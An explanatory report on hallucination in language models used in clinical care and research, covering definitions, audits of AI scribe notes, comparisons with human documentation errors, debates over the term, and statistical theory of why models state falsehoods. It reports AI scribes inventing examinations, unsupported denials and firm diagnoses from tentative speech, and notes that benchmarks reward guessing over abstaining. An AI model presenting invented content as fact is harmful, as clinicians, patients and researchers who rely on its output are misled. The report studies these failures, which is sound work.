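# Hallucination in language models and its safety in clinical research and care

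## What does it mean to say that a language model hallucinates?

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact although the available evidence contradicts or does not support it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Clinicians and medical researchers now use them to write up consultations, summarise the literature, extract data from study reports and answer clinical questions. In any of these tasks, a hallucination can end up in a patient's file or a published result, and it is usually as fluent as the text around it.

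*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of hallucination from a test that ran the same consultations through three commercial products that draft clinical notes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The resulting note had a physical-examination section that described the patient's rash. The description may well have been accurate, but the examination never happened, and a later reader of the note would have no reason to doubt that it did.

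### Models, trials and records

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), the training procedure compares that prediction with what the writer actually put, and it then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. To use the finished model, a person supplies a prompt, which may be a bare question or an instruction with a long document attached. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

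P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

That expression contains no term for truth. The probable continuation is often true, and developers add later rounds of training that reward good answers, but a probable continuation can still be false. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stress in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that training favours the most likely output over the most accurate one.

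In retrieval, a search program finds guidelines, trial reports or pages of a patient's file relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers using both these documents and what it learned in training. Readers can check the answer against the documents, but the model can still contradict or go beyond them, and Granstedt and colleagues point out that the search may return poor or outdated ones.

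A clinical trial tests a treatment on people under a protocol that the investigators write in advance. They usually assign participants at random to the treatment or to a comparison, and measure the same outcomes in both groups. A systematic review collects the studies on a question by a stated search method, extracts their results and, where the studies are similar enough, pools them into one estimate. People who write treatment guidelines rely heavily on these reviews. A patient record contains one person's notes, test results, prescriptions and letters. Its purpose is to support care, but researchers also use it, for example to find people eligible for a trial or to follow patients who were never enrolled in one. If a record describes an examination that never took place, researchers can therefore end up using it as data years later.

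An AI scribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note for the patient's record. With the scribe described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, the clinician obtains the patient's consent, presses a button in a phone app, and has a draft to review, most often within a minute of stopping the recording. Scribes typically combine two programs. The one in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, which a Singapore hospital built for itself, first converts speech into a transcript and then uses a language model to condense the transcript into a note. Either step can introduce errors. In one note that Fox and colleagues audited, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The note alone does not show whether the error occurred when the software transcribed the speech or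 when it wrote the note.

### Unfaithful and untrue

To call a sentence a hallucination, one has to compare it with source evidence. For a clinical note, the source evidence is the recording or transcript of the consultation. For a summary of a trial, it is the trial report, and for an answer to an open medical question, it is the published literature.

A model's sentence is unfaithful if it contradicts or goes beyond the source in the prompt, and factually wrong if it is false of the world. A sentence can have one fault or both. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction between faithfulness and factuality.

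The two properties can occur in any combination. In the table below, the examples in the upper row are invented, and those in the lower row come from AI-written notes. The true but unfaithful example is from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), and the false one is from Fox and colleagues.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
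|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the source** | A patient says that she is allergic to penicillin. She is, and the note records the allergy. | A patient gives the wrong year for an operation, and the note records the year he gave. |
| **Unfaithful to the source** | The note adds an assessment of chronic cough. The clinician never voiced it, but it is accurate. | A patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. The note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody mentioned. |

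Most of the confusion comes from the off-diagonal cells, where output is faithful but false or unfaithful but correct. A scribe that accurately records a patient's mistake has done its job. Similarly, a model that accurately summarises a fraudulent trial has produced a faithful summary of false results, and comparing the summary with the trial report will not reveal that the results are false. The cough assessment is an example of unfaithful but correct output. The reviewers who worked for Asgari and colleagues labelled it a hallucination while noting that it was correct. Their label is defensible because readers take a note as an account of what the clinician found and concluded, and even a correct guess misrepresents that. The telephone note has the same fault because the clinician did not see the rash, whatever the truth about it.

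Researchers also classify hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic. In work on automatic summarisation, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports both kinds in summaries of mechanical thrombectomies, procedures to pull a clot out of a brain artery. One summary recorded a successful outcome as unsuccessful, which is intrinsic. Another described two stretches of artery that the report's findings never mention, which is extrinsic.

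Authors define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. For Cossio, "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the training data or with reality. The accurate cough assessment is therefore not an extrinsic hallucination by this definition, though it is one in the summarisation sense. Cossio's "intrinsic" is also broad, covering logical inconsistencies within the output and even cases where the model leaves out crucial details of a document, which most clinical studies count separately as omissions. A percentage of "extrinsic hallucinations" means little unless the reader knows which definition the study used.

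### Working definitions in medicine

The definition in Asgari and colleagues is among the easiest to apply. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if they found no evidence for it there. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers marked a hallucination as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and otherwise as minor. They also sorted the hallucinations into four types:

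- Fabrications are things nobody mentioned, such as an urgent referral to the emergency department.
- Negations deny what someone did mention: "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot.
- Contextual errors mix up real details. One note moved the mould in a patient's home to the workplace.
- Causal errors invent a link between two facts, as when a note called chest pain "possibly stress related" although the physician had drawn no such connection.

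A stricter definition, also used in medical research, counts output as a medical hallucination only if it is factually wrong, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, and the fault could alter a clinical decision. This definition would exclude most of what Asgari's reviewers called minor.

Granstedt and colleagues add a different condition, plausibility. They classify every error of a medical device by its impact on the task and by how believable it is, and reserve "hallucination" for errors above some threshold of believability, whether impactful or benign. Their clearest example comes from CT scanning. When a scanner captures too few angles, the image shows streaks that anyone can see and trace to the machine. When an AI program sharpened a low-resolution scan, it added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features, which could be recognized as errors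 only by comparison with a reference image of the same patient. Both kinds of error matter clinically, but only the added features count as hallucinations under this definition.

The extra condition matters in practice because believable errors get past a clinician's intuition. A device that makes fewer serious errors could therefore still do more harm if those errors are harder to spot. But the condition also makes the definition depend on the observer, since the same wrong sentence may be a hallucination to a patient and an obvious mistake to a doctor. Granstedt and colleagues accept this and leave the threshold for each use to future studies.

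At the broad end stands Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, who tested models with deliberately difficult medical prompts. Their scheme has seven categories:

1. false or outdated medical facts
2. incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated references
3. faulty chains of reasoning
4. neglect, distortion or fabrication of the context in the prompt
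5. harmful or unsafe recommendations
6. failure to follow instructions
7. other inaccuracies, such as conflating gender with biological sex

*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, names four types: factual, context-conflicting, input-conflicting and citation hallucinations. This list is useful as a checklist of things that go wrong, but it is very loose as a definition. For example, a model that writes ten accurate lines when asked for two has failed to follow an instruction, but few readers would call that a hallucination.

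There is also a mathematical definition, by Xu and colleagues, which Cossio sets out. Let f be a function that gives the one correct output f(s) for every input s, and let h[i] be the model after stage i of its training. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

∀i ∈ ℕ, ∃s ∈ S such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s),

that is, if at every stage of training there remains at least one input on which its output differs from the correct one. The definition makes theorems possible, but it fits clinical work badly. It describes a model as a whole, where an auditor needs to judge single sentences. It assumes exactly one correct output, although two good doctors would write two different notes of the same visit. And an answer of "I don't know" counts against the model wherever f(s) is something else, whereas in medicine such an abstention is often the safest output.

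An entry in the notes that Fox and colleagues audited shows how much the choice of definition matters. A patient had taken their own temperature at home, and the note listed it among the vital signs as an observed measurement of 13.7°C. Asgari's reviewers would call this a hallucination because nothing in the transcript supports it, and it would also fall under Pan's fourth category. It probably would not count under the FDA staff's definition or the decision-based one, because no clinician would believe that a living patient has a body temperature of 13.7°C. However, Granstedt and colleagues allow the observer to be an algorithm, and a program that collects vital signs from thousands of records for a study might accept the number.

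People can disagree about whether a transcript supports a sentence, even though this is a simple test. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked a patient about hearing voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician admired the translation into psychiatric terms, but the paper cautions that such wording may imply that the clinician explicitly assessed a symptom when they had asked about it differently or not at all.

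Cases like this are common enough to affect the totals. Fox and colleagues cite Vachhani and colleagues (2026), a vendor's research team that assessed the same notes twice. The team flagged 35.2% of the notes when it counted reasonable clinical inference as unsupported, and 9.1% when it counted such inference as supported.

Studies of scribes also differ in which other errors they count as hallucinations. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* counts omissions, hallucinations and factual inaccuracies separately, so its hallucination figure excludes any error it classes as an inaccuracy. *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies use the word only for factual inaccuracies, while others include clinical inconsistencies and omissions. A difference of a few percentage points between two hallucination rates may therefore be due entirely to different definitions.

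### The quarrel over the word

Many people who study hallucination in language models dislike the term. In medicine a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, as Cossio notes, and a model that writes a false sentence has not perceived anything. The word suggests a mind that normally sees the world correctly but occasionally sees things that aren't there. It also causes trouble in psychiatry, where records use the same word for a symptom. People who defend the term usually argue that it is established, that none of the definitions above mentions perception, and that people understand plenty of other dead metaphors, such as "computer virus".

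The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation". Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a guide to managing the risks of such systems, applies the word to false content that a system presents confidently and that may mislead users. In neurology, confabulation occurs when some patients with damaged memories fill a gap with a false recollection that they believe, without intending to deceive anyone. The term therefore avoids the implication of perception carried by "hallucination", does not imply deceit, and captures the fluency of the output. Critics reply that it is still a diagnosis borrowed from human patients. They argue that it presupposes a speaker who remembers and believes things, and suggests a fault in an ability that otherwise tracks the truth.

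"Fabrication" avoids the clinical associations of "hallucination" but can suggest intent. US federal policy on research misconduct defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, and a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. An invented reference is not evidence that the model had any of these states of mind, though a researcher who submits it without checking it may well have been reckless. The word can still describe the output, an account of something that does not exist, without implying a motive.

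Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "bullshit" describes the output of language models better than "hallucination" does. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, which distinguished the liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true or false so long as it serves his purpose. They argued that a false sentence is not a malfunction, because the same process produces the true ones. They also separated "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention, and held that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

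One reply is that indifference is itself an attitude, so a program without attitudes can't be indifferent to the truth. The category of soft bullshit partly answers this, since it depends only on how someone or something produces the text. Another reply is that the charge is overstated, because developers do reward correct answers in the later stages of training. The more serious problem for anyone auditing a clinical note is that the label covers everything a model writes, so the auditor still needs another term to distinguish an invented dose from a correct one.

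Every available term has misleading associations, so this report uses the most familiar one, "hallucination", without implying perception or intent. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact and that the source evidence contradicts or does not support. The requirement that the model present the statement as fact excludes a fictional patient that a teacher asked for and a field that the model left blank. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* includes a similar condition in its definition. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the thing described does not exist or did not happen, like the examination over the telephone. This report counts omissions separately. A major error is one that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, or a study's result, if nobody corrected it. Figures from researchers who counted by a different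 rule need to be read with that rule in mind.

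## How does a hallucination differ from an ordinary mistake?

A hallucination is a kind of mistake that overlaps with several others, such as copying errors, bad inferences and errors repeated from someone else. To show how they differ, the example below uses an invented trial report and six invented statements that a model might write about it.

> *This report is invented.* Investigators randomly assigned 240 adults with frequent migraine to a daily 50 mg tablet or a placebo. By the end of the 12-week trial, monthly migraine days had fallen by 3.1 with the tablet and by 1.9 with the placebo, a difference of 1.2 days. On the tablet, 16 people reported dizziness, and one fainted and needed hospital treatment.

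The dose in the report is a misprint. The participants took 5 mg, as the trial's protocol shows.

| The model's statement | What went wrong | Faithful to the report? | True? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migraine days fell by 1.3 a month on the tablet." | Transposed digits | No | No | Yes |
| "At 12 months, 68% of patients on the tablet still had fewer migraines." | Nobody measured this | No | No such result exists | Yes, a fabrication |
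| "Some patients on the tablet felt dizzy." | Leaves out the fainting | Yes | Yes | No, an omission |
| "Migraine is more common in women than in men." | Not in the report | No | Yes | Yes, in a summary of the report |
| "Patients took 50 mg a day." | Copies the misprint | Yes | No | No, a factual error |
| "The tablet prevents three migraine days a month." | Ignores the improvement on placebo | No | No | Yes, through faulty reasoning |

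The 12-month result is the clearest hallucination, since nothing in the report corresponds to it. The transposed number is also a hallucination, because the report contradicts it. But a tired research assistant could have made the same mistake, and anyone who looks up the line will see what happened. Studies that count factual inaccuracies separately would probably classify it as one of those.

The sentence about women is a hallucination only because it appears in a summary, where readers will assume that it comes from the trial report. If the model had marked it as background, the source evidence would be the wider literature, which supports it. Whether the omission counts as a hallucination also depends on the wording. "Some patients felt dizzy" is true but incomplete, while "the only side effect was dizziness" contradicts the report and would be a hallucination.

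Researchers disagree most about cases like the last statement. The figure of three days is correct as a fall from the starting level, but people on the placebo improved by 1.9 days, so the tablet accounts for only 1.2. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use the decision-based definition, which covers logical inconsistency. Physicians who audited the residual hallucinations in the paper's tests traced 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, and the paper concludes that medical hallucination comes more from faulty reasoning than from missing knowledge. That conclusion depends partly on the definition, because classifying bad inferences separately would have left fewer reasoning failures among the hallucinations.

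### Can a reader tell from the sentence?

Hallucinations have no visible mark that distinguishes them from ordinary mistakes. The marks usually proposed are that the statement has no basis in any source, contains many specific and plausible details, sounds confident and so gives no warning, and can't be traced back to its origin.

The 12-month result has no basis in any source, but the transposed number and the faulty inference both do. So do many of the examinations that scribes recorded for telephone consultations, which makes the distinction harder to draw. Fox and colleagues describe these as the patient's history rewritten as an examination, so the patient supplied the content and the software invented only the act of examining. In one consultation, they also found that two products recorded a treatment as delivered although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. The published taxonomies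 had no category for this failure, in which the treatment was again mentioned in the recording.

Conversely, a slip can produce something that doesn't exist. Google's medical model Med-Gemini named a "basilar ganglia" in a preprint, and Duke Health relays the question of whether this was a typo or something more. The brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery, so a typo and a confusion of the two would look the same.

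Specific detail makes a false statement persuasive, but it doesn't distinguish hallucinations from human errors. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researcher Eyal Klang reports that a single made-up term in a question could set off a detailed, decisive and entirely fictional answer. Human errors can be just as specific. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared filmed discussions on surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals with the notes that interns wrote. On one round, the team said that a patient's stomach tube had drained 100 mL and the abdominal drain 20 mL, but the intern wrote 600 mL and 280 mL. Some hallucinations are vague, like the "No other significant symptoms" in one AI-written note, and others are wildly implausible, like a body temperature of 13.7°C.

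Confidence is harder to assess, because a model's wording may not show how certain it is. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) estimated certainty from scores such as the probability that a model assigns to its answer. They looked at trivia questions that three small models could answer correctly but sometimes got wrong when the prompt changed. The models were highly certain of between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had earlier found a similar range of 10–40%, and also found that models were often uncertain of correct answers. So the models were uncertain about most of the wrong answers, but a reader can't tell how certain a model was from the answer alone.

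People drop warnings as well. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations. They found a recurring fault they call hardened uncertainty. In one case, a clinician had said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

The lack of a trail back to a source comes closest to a real difference between a hallucination and an ordinary mistake, at least for references. A reader can usually find a paper whose page number is wrong, but can't find a paper that was invented. For other kinds of statement, tracing an error depends on what records people kept. An auditor with the transcript can see that cetirizine in a note began as Cetraben, but a doctor who has only the note can't. None of these marks replaces checking the statement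 against its source.

### Facts that a model lacks and facts that it fails to produce

Some researchers instead distinguish hallucinations from ordinary mistakes by their cause. A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the fact in training, or despite having learned it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases in three small models of the time. They asked a model each trivia question six times. If the right answer never appeared, they classified the fact as missing. If it appeared every time, they asked again with a different prompt.

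The mildest of the new prompts was an instruction to be factual and precise, with one worked example. Even with this prompt, a model that had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron called it a pentagon. Across all the prompts, some of which contained planted errors, the models gave wrong answers on roughly 4% to 24% of the facts they held. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts the models held, but no more than 3.2% of the errors on facts they lacked.

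Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took the question to larger and newer models, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For a question q, let g(q) be the share of a model's gradable answers that are correct, over eight attempts. The model encodes a fact f if

∃q ∈ E_f such that g(q) > 0.5,

where E_f contains two prompts that reproduce the text leading up to the fact in its Wikipedia article. It knows the fact if

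∀q ∈ Q_f, g(q) > 0.5,

where Q_f contains four questions without that text. Two of these run in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since encoding requires one success and knowing requires four. But *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) provides separate evidence that models encode facts they cannot reliably recall. Training that rewarded a model's own rare correct answers made its recall more reliable without teaching it new facts, so the right answer must already have been a possible but unlikely output.

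Simhi's team argues that a model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should abstain, whereas a better prompt may be enough for a model that already has the fact. This distinction is less relevant to clinical notes and trial summaries. No model has learned in training what a patient said this morning, and no model could have recalled the invented 12-month result correctly with more effort. A reader who sees only a wrong answer also can't tell which cause produced it.

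### Faithful and still false

AI scribes can copy an interpreter's error into a clinical note, much as the misprint in the invented trial was copied. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenarios in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Medical students acted them out, and the team played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe repeated 11 of the 20 errors in its notes and the other repeated 12. In one scene, a caregiver said in Spanish that the patient, a boy, had an itchy throat, but the interpreter said "burning". Both scribes' notes recorded a burning throat, which matched the interpreter's English but misstated the boy's symptom.

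But the recording also contained the Spanish, so the source contradicted itself. One scribe sometimes picked up the Spanish, and recorded a wheeze that the interpreter had left out. Interpreting errors in patients' words reached the notes far more often (8 of 10 for one scribe, all 10 for the other) than errors in clinicians' words (3 and 2 of 10). The researchers suggest that the scribes may give more weight to the clinician's own words. The researchers had only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the Spanish was lost in transcription or in summarising.

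Some passed-on errors are also hallucinations. In one case, a clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes' notes recorded that the patient denied black stools. The researchers counted this as a passed-on error, but it is also a hallucination, since the patient was never asked about them. Excluding such unsupported denials would have reduced the two scribes' totals from 11 to 9 and from 12 to 11.

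The opposite happened with a painkiller. The clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes gave six hours, which the study counts as a success. But one stated that the patient "was advised" to take them every six hours, when the patient had heard four. A real patient who followed the interpreter would take about 6 g of acetaminophen a day, above the usual adult maximum of 4 g, and the record would not show why.

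A good note can avoid some of this by stating where its information came from. The physician's article *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (Bahamonde, 2026) says that hallucinations blur what was observed, inferred and verified, that a medical note keeps these separate, and that unverified does not mean false. An audit can easily overlook that last point. If a patient says that penicillin once gave her a rash, the transcript fully supports "patient reports a rash with penicillin", even though nobody has tested her for an allergy. Changing the line to "confirmed penicillin allergy" would create a hallucination, but deleting it as unverified would be a dangerous omission.

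Vendors differ most from this advice in how they treat inferences. The scribe company Abridge puts reasonable inferences in a separate category, between claims with direct support and claims with none. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) count them as supported in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They argue that when a patient has taken ibuprofen daily for six months and has burning pain after meals, a note should list an ulcer or reflux as a working diagnosis even if the clinician never named one. Clinicians may well share this view, since human annotators marked 10.4% of claims as hallucinated, close to the 9.1% from the team's lenient automated count.

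The word "likely" in "likely ulcer" at least marks the diagnosis as an inference. But "in no acute distress" is also acceptable under the lenient count if the patient's vital signs are normal. That phrase describes how the patient looked, which normal vital signs don't establish. It presents an inference as an observation, which Bahamonde warns about.

### What people get wrong

Doctors also record examinations that nobody saw them perform. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers shadowed nine trainee emergency physicians, who thought the study was about how they spent their time. Across 180 encounters, observers could confirm only 53.2% of the body systems recorded as examined, counting only entries that implied a visible action. The paper points to automatically filled text as a possible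 cause. A reader of these notes is in much the same position as a reader of the telephone notes.

Unsupported entries may fall in different places in human-written and AI-written notes. When patients came in with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, observers failed to confirm only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The trainees seem to have examined the areas relevant to the complaint and let the template fill in the rest. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, by contrast, allergy and medication information was one of the main areas of failure. The comparison is rough, since that audit discarded unimportant errors before counting, but it suggests that clinicians' habits for reading each other's notes may not work for AI-written ones.

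Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI and physician notes from 97 recorded visits. The study came from Suki, which sells an AI scribe. For each visit, the scribe wrote one note and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the same recording. Two clinicians reviewed each pair without knowing which note was which. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%.

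The 20% is hard to interpret because reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content, so they may have ticked "yes" for ordinary slips. Fox and colleagues remark that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the result reflects the standard as much as the product. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both. But only one physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes, and the AI notes date from October 2024.

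Elsewhere, people leave out far more than they get wrong. On the ward rounds that Treloar and colleagues filmed, interns recorded 4.1% of the important points incorrectly and left out 28.3%. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of 49 visits by US veterans, judged that most notes lacked thoroughness and that 31 accurately reflected the issues patients had raised. The AI audit of clinicians' notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 notes, averaging 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. The audit's standard is stricter than ordinary practice, since a doctor may reasonably leave things out of a short note.

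The closest human equivalent in the research literature is the misquoted source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) examined whether cited papers support the claims made for them, leaving aside misspelt names and wrong page numbers. It pooled 46 studies and found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source, with no improvement since the 1980s. In one case, a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that did not mention the condition. An auditor would call that sentence a hallucination if a model had written it, even though the cited papers existed.

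Error rates for study data vary widely with the task. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies from 1978 to 2008 and found errors in 6.57% of data fields that people had extracted from medical records. The rate was 0.29% when one person typed in data from forms and 0.14% when two people did so independently. For systematic reviews, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate of about 30% when one person extracts the data, counting even small discrepancies. A model that gets 3% of fields wrong would therefore be more accurate than some of these methods and far less accurate than others.

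### Does the category earn its keep?

One can argue that hallucinations are errors like any other. A statistical account derives them from the same misclassification that produces errors in other predictive systems. *HACK* counts any answer that differs from the dataset's as a hallucination, which makes "hallucination" and "error" synonyms. Palm's reviewers found hallucinations in physicians' work too. And a patient who receives the wrong drug is no better off if the cause was an ordinary mistake rather than a hallucination.

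The psychiatrist Robin Emsley prefers the stronger label "fabrications and falsifications", partly because calling these errors hallucinations makes light of the real hallucinations that patients suffer (KevinMD, 2025). Apart from their suggestion of blame, the two terms usefully distinguish inventing a result from altering a real one.

Some of these distinctions are worth keeping, mostly because a check that works on one kind of failure can be nearly useless on another. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error, and had AI models read the transcript and score each note. Across eight judge setups, the flawed note got the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in 50–63% when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions did not solve the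 problem, but detection improved when the judge had to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note.

The same applies to the invented trial. Someone who compares each sentence of the summary with the report will catch the transposed digits, the 12-month result and the remark about women. To notice the missing hospital case, they have to work from the report to the summary instead. Only a reader who understands what the placebo group is for will catch the bad inference. The 50 mg dose matches the report, so finding that error requires checking the protocol.

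## Why do language models state things that are not so?

Language models state falsehoods partly for statistical reasons. A program that learns to imitate text will guess at facts it cannot work out, and most tests developers use to compare models give credit for lucky guesses but none for admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument with proofs. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer.

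### Facts without a pattern

The theory began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard works well if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that writes whole sentences of this sort by picking likely words will nearly always write something false, because far more such sentences are false than true and no rule distinguishes the true ones. A rule does determine whether 572 is less than 120,523, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get that wrong.

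Their result concerns calibrated models. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Similarly, the statements that a calibrated language model writes with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Kalai and Vempala proved that such a model hallucinates on patternless facts at a rate of at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text, even if everything in that text is true. Their proof covered only unprompted text and did not allow for "I don't know" as an answer. The 2025 paper extends the analysis to include prompts and that answer.

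Hallucination comes from fitting the model to the text at all, although a particular model design can add errors of its own. People often blame the fact that models write one word at a time, but both papers reject this as a statistical cause. Any way of assigning probabilities to whole documents can be rewritten as a way of predicting the next token, and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

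### From writing statements to judging them

The 2025 proof compares writing with a simpler task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half drawn at random from all the plausible errors. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. A language model can do this without further training, because it already assigns every statement a probability: one labels a statement valid if its probability is above a cut-off, and invalid otherwise. The theorem links the model's mistakes on this task to the errors it writes:

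err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own output lands above the cut-off and how often real text does.

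The cut-off is 1/|E|, and the factor of 2 comes from comparing err with err_iiv on each side of it. Suppose the model gives a false statement a probability above the cut-off. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so it adds that much to err_iiv. The model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err.

Below the cut-off, the mistakes are true statements that the model labels invalid. These mistakes add half their share of real text to err_iiv. If the model is calibrated, its output falls below the cut-off about as often as real text does. True statements below the cut-off can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be false.

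In an invented example, a model has to state how many people enrolled in a trial that its training text never mentioned. Any number from 1 to 1,000 is plausible, so one answer is valid and 999 are errors. With no information about the trial, the model gives each number a probability of 1/1,000, which is below the cut-off of 1/999. It therefore labels every number invalid, including the right one, and mislabels half of the pile. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/999 − 0, or 99.9%, and the model gives a wrong number 999 times in 1,000.

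The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) as all the probabilities above the cut-off are scaled up or down together. If δ were large, this rescaling would reduce the loss, so completed training should already have made the change. Evidence from GPT-4 fits this argument. After the first stage of training, its probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they matched less closely after OpenAI trained it further with rewards.

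### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them the training text mentions only once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it.

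Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training text. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" picks the question with the fewest.

Suppose that 20% of the trial-enrolment facts in the training text appear only once. The bound then implies that a base model (one that has had only the first stage of training) will state a wrong enrolment figure at least roughly 20% of the time. The bound's other terms lower this figure, especially when the training text is small. With 100 million examples, 999 wrong answers per trial and perfect calibration, the bound is 20 − 0.2 − 1.5, or 18.3%. With a million examples it is 8.0%, and with 10,000 it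 falls below zero, so it no longer sets a minimum error rate.

The 20% has to be a share of mentions, which can differ a lot from the share of trials. If 20 trials out of 100 appear once and the other 80 appear ten times each, there are 820 mentions and the singleton rate is only 2.4%. The bound is also an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text. A base model will rarely get a famous trial's enrolment wrong, but someone who asks mostly about obscure trials should expect an error rate far above 20%. More text does not necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

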